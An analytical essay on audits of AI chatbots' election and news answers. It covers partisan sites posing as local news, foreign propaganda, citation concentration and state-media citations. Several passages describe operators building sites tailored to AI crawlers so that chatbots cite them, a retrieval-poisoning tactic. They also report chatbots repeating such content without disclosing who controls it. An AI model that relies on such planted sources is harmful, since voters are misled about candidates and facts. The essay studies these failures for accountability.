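In laboratory tests, researchers choose the articles a model reads. A deployed assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini runs its own search, and outsiders can't see how it picks sources. Auditors therefore question the live products and record the answers and the pages they link to. Several recent audits cover the American midterm elections of November 2026. These are an easier test than the shooting in the square because the United States has many independent outlets, although some of the sites involved hide whom they serve.

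### Campaign sites that look like local news

In September 2026, NewsGuard, the company that scores news sites, published an audit of seven chatbots in *Politico*. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), the audit's election questions involved twelve partisan sites that resemble local newspapers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site, but only one answer told the user that a site it cited was partisan.

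| Chatbot | Answers that cited a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

These percentages fit 24 answers per chatbot, so Copilot and Claude differ by one answer, while ChatGPT and Grok differ by ten. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of all answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The progressive networks published much more often during the period, which gave the search systems more to find, so this gap doesn't show that the chatbots preferred the left.

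NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this result because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. But anyone can check whether an answer links to a particular site, and local reporters at the *Juneau Independent* had already traced two of the sites to the groups behind them. They linked The Alaska Independent to a group called American Independent Media and The Alaska Navigator to One Nation, a Republican-aligned group.

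Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) describes a similar test that NPR ran in October, involving a network of 37 sites that mostly promote Democrats. Someone had set up all the sites on September 15 and registered all but one within eight minutes, but NPR couldn't find out who. NPR asked ChatGPT 37 questions, and 19 of the answers cited the network. For example, when NPR asked which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, whose 16 stories were all about McCann.

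The operator built the sites for chatbots. The sites explicitly allow a long list of AI crawlers, and many of their articles are written as questions and answers. A search system that looks for the passage closest to a voter's question is likely to rank such an article highly.

Gemini cited none of the sites and declined to answer seven of the questions. Google told NPR that it had detected a policy violation and acted on it, so Gemini may have avoided these sites because Google removed them from its results, not because it has better judgement than ChatGPT. NPR asked each question only once, and a chatbot's answers vary. But after OpenAI had responded to the findings, NPR ran one question five more times, and ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time.

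One person can have a similar effect. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes a *Washington Post* test of how often AI assistants cited the Ballot Brief, a site that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its election answers and Copilot in 75%. An audit's results can also go out of date quickly. Claude first relied on voter guides from nonprofit groups, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the *Post*'s second round of tests.

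NewsGuard and NPR asked about subjects that the partisan sites covered, so their results show how often assistants cite the sites on those subjects, but not how often users see them overall. If 2% of election questions touched on those subjects, and assistants cited the sites in half of those answers, 1% of all election answers would cite them. For a voter asking about a small race that few other outlets cover, though, the relevant figure is about half.

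### Foreign falsehoods

An answer can cite a partisan site without repeating anything false. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment that measured falsehood directly. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?") about each. In July they put the 30 questions, in English, to six chatbots and four search engines, and also checked the AI summaries that three of the search engines place above their results.

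An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the premise or the sourcing accurately at some point, and reached the right conclusion. About three quarters of the chatbots' answers did all three. In June, for example, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and outlets aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, every chatbot pointed out the faulty premise.

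The summaries did worse. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Ordinary search results left a falsehood completely unchallenged less often than the summaries did as a group, but more often than the chatbots did. This comparison was lenient towards ordinary search, because a page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. A user who clicked only the first link could still have been misled by a page that passed. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and that people rarely ask such questions.

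These chatbots seem less likely to repeat propaganda than older ones. In a 2024 audit, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories from a Russian network of 167 fake local news sites, and the chatbots repeated the stories in a third of their responses. The comparison is rough because the two audits used different stories.

NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15 stories in the 2026 experiment, so evidence against them existed. A captured press leaves many questionable sources and few reliable ones. AI tools are wrong more often under those conditions, according to a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, which NPR also cites.

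Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, ran a harder test by altering a small detail in questions about real news so that each question assumed something false. Chatbots that had answered 88% to 96% of the normal questions correctly got only 19% to 70% of the altered ones right, and the most vulnerable accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Journalists had written about the monastery, but nobody had published corrections of the details these researchers made up, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results. A user who asks why the police opened fire on the marchers is closer to the second situation, since there is no published correction for the assistant to find.

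Very recent propaganda may be hard for assistants to handle for the same reason. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a Russia-linked fake video about James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas. The video appeared the day after early voting began there, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its false claims. This single incident can't show how often such failures happen.

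### Accuracy on ordinary questions

Assistants do well on ordinary news questions when a reliable outlet has covered the story. Over two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reports in six languages. The best four answered over 90% correctly. In a later check without answer options, scores fell by 16% to 17% on average.

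In Hindi, 79% of the chatbots' answers were correct, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. When answering in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Over 70% of all errors came from failing to find the right source, and the chatbots usually answered correctly once they had found it. But the researchers took the BBC's report as the truth, so this study doesn't test how an assistant chooses between State Television and Opposition TV.

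AI summaries in web browsers are also fairly accurate, in the sense that they match the source article. In the study by Xia and colleagues, which found that these summaries tone down slanted wording, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences in an average summary and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. Accuracy was almost the same for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. However, a summary that accurately matches a State Television article would repeat the article's errors.

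A study by the company Forum AI seems to contradict these results. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions, and that 90% of their election answers failed on at least one of accuracy, bias or source selection. However, just under 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so at least 54% must have failed only on bias or source selection, which are more a matter of judgement.

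The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) adds that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors. Length could be part of the reason. If each claim is 98% likely to be right, an answer with five claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 20 claims has about a 33% chance.

### Which outlets the assistants cite

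In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) examined what assistants cite when people ask their own questions. The data came from AI Search Arena, a site where users compare answers from two AI systems, and covered 12 models between March and May 2025. Of about 366,000 citations, 9% went to news outlets.

| Provider | Left-leaning | Center | Right-leaning | Share of news citations going to the top 20 outlets |
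|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% | 67.3% |
| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% | 31.9% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% | 28.5% |

(Yang's text gives the center figures for Google and Perplexity the other way round, but the rows then don't add up to 100%.)

Laboratory tests of citations also found a lean to the left. Yang scored each outlet by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared it on Twitter, so the labels describe an outlet's American audience, not its text. On this scale, Reuters is in the center, while the Russian news site RBC and the Chinese portal Sina are left-leaning. The scale helps little in judging Russian or Chinese outlets, because a reader mainly needs to know how close they are to the government.

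OpenAI's models sent 22.8% of their news citations to Reuters. Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, measured this kind of concentration in 77 countries using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares in percent. If four outlets get 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a country's news traffic, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If an assistant gives them 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of its citations, the citation index is 4,350, or 1.45 times as high.

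In the typical country, citations were more concentrated than traffic for all five systems in the main data. The ratio ranged from 1.23 for Grok to 2.08 for Gemini, and grouping outlets by owner lowered these figures to between 1.11 and 1.79. Part of the effect may be unavoidable, because an answer has room for only a few sources. Popularity doesn't fully explain which outlets benefit, since the most-cited outlet was also the most-visited in only 21 of 76 countries.

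The systems also ranked outlets more similarly than popularity alone would predict, with a typical correlation of 0.65 between two systems instead of about 0.26. A user who checks one assistant's answer with a second may get some of the same outlets, so the two answers can't be assumed to be independent. Checking still helps, because each company's models favour some different outlets.

### State-controlled outlets and the language of the question

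Concentration matters more if the government controls the outlets that benefit. Carragher and Carley found no preference for state-controlled media in their main data, which came from English questions. They then examined questions from AI Search Arena, which Yang also used, that users had asked in their own country's language. For these questions, state-controlled outlets received 1.65 times as many citations as commercial outlets with the same traffic. State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of citations to these countries' own outlets when users asked in the national language, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English.

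The figure of 1.65 arises because assistants cite commercial outlets less than their traffic would predict, not because they favour state media over what people read. State-controlled outlets received 1.01 times the citations that their traffic would predict, while commercial outlets received only 0.61 times. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a report from an American think tank that campaigns against foreign propaganda, points to a cause that also affects training corpora: leading newspapers often charge readers or block AI crawlers, and state media don't. However, FDD was writing about newspapers in democracies.

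The study covers 2,961 citations in 16 countries. Russia and China account for about nine in ten of the citations to state-controlled outlets, so there is little evidence from other countries.

| Country | Citations to its own outlets | Of these, to state-controlled outlets | Number its traffic would predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,037 | 233 | about 298 |
| China | 689 | 158 | about 116 |
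| Vietnam | 625 | 16 | about 5 |
| Hungary | 55 | 0 | about 2 |

Even in Russia, the assistants cited state-controlled outlets less than the outlets' traffic would predict, though the shortfall was larger for commercial outlets. When Carragher and Carley treated each country as one case, state-controlled outlets did better than predicted in seven countries and worse in three, a split that could easily be due to chance. They describe their findings about AI as hypotheses for later studies to test.

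Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media as questions in English did, and questions in Mandarin produced 2.5 times as many to Chinese state media. But users chose their own questions, and people writing in Russian probably ask more about Russian affairs, so language may not explain the whole gap.

If the gap is real, it adds to the effect of language that Waight and colleagues found. A user who asked about the square in the country's own language could get a model that describes the government more favourably, and more of the government's own pages as sources. Chatbots' success against Russian propaganda in English is therefore weak evidence about what a user in Moscow would get.

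### Telling the user who controls a source

Audits can disagree about the same answer because they count different things. Suppose that the police did fire first, and that an assistant gives one of these answers:

| Answer | Cites a partisan outlet | Omits who controls the source | Misleads about the shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The crowd fired first", with a link to State Television | yes | yes | yes |
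| "State Television, which the government controls, blames the crowd", with a link | yes | no | no |
| "The crowd fired first", with a link to a foreign site that copied State Television | perhaps not | yes | yes |

NewsGuard's September audit counted what the first two columns describe, while its experiment with NPR mainly tested the third. An assistant could therefore do badly on one test and well on the other. Citing state-aligned sources and misleading users may still be connected. NPR found that these sources appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a falsehood than when it succeeded.

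The second answer is the best of the three, and assistants can give it. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT explained that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. But it almost never identified partisan sites in the election audit, perhaps because they are less well known than Chinese state media. The Alaska Independent's website, for example, was only four months old at the time.

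Assistants also name the wrong source. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots have confused established publications with Russian imitations. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* reports that chatbots also cite republished or AI-summarised copies of articles in preference to the originals. In the square, this could make a State News Agency dispatch look like an independent report from abroad.

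Companies tend to respond that users can check the links. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT cites a range of sources so that people can "make their own judgements". But Carragher and Carley cite an estimate that users click only about one AI citation in twenty, and someone who opens the Kalamazoo Beacon will find a site that describes itself as local reporting. Users also don't seem to prefer better-sourced answers. In 1,534 comparisons between two answers that both cited news, Yang found that neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited outlets significantly affected which answer people preferred. A company that trained its assistant mainly on such preferences would have little reason to add disclosures.

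FDD recommends that AI companies give state-controlled media less prominence. This could work for an American asking about Ukraine, but in Yemen it would demote both administrations' outlets and leave the user with less information about what each side claims. It would also make any admissions by those outlets harder to find. Labeling the reports instead would keep them available and show the user which side published them.

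Disclosure is easiest when someone has already identified a site's owner. The *Juneau Independent* published its findings about the two Alaskan sites in August, seven weeks before NewsGuard's audit came out, so an assistant could have found them by searching for each site's name. Nobody has publicly identified the owner of the Kalamazoo Beacon, but an assistant that looked through the site could still have told the user that the owner is unknown, that the site was a few weeks old, and that all its stories were about the same candidate.
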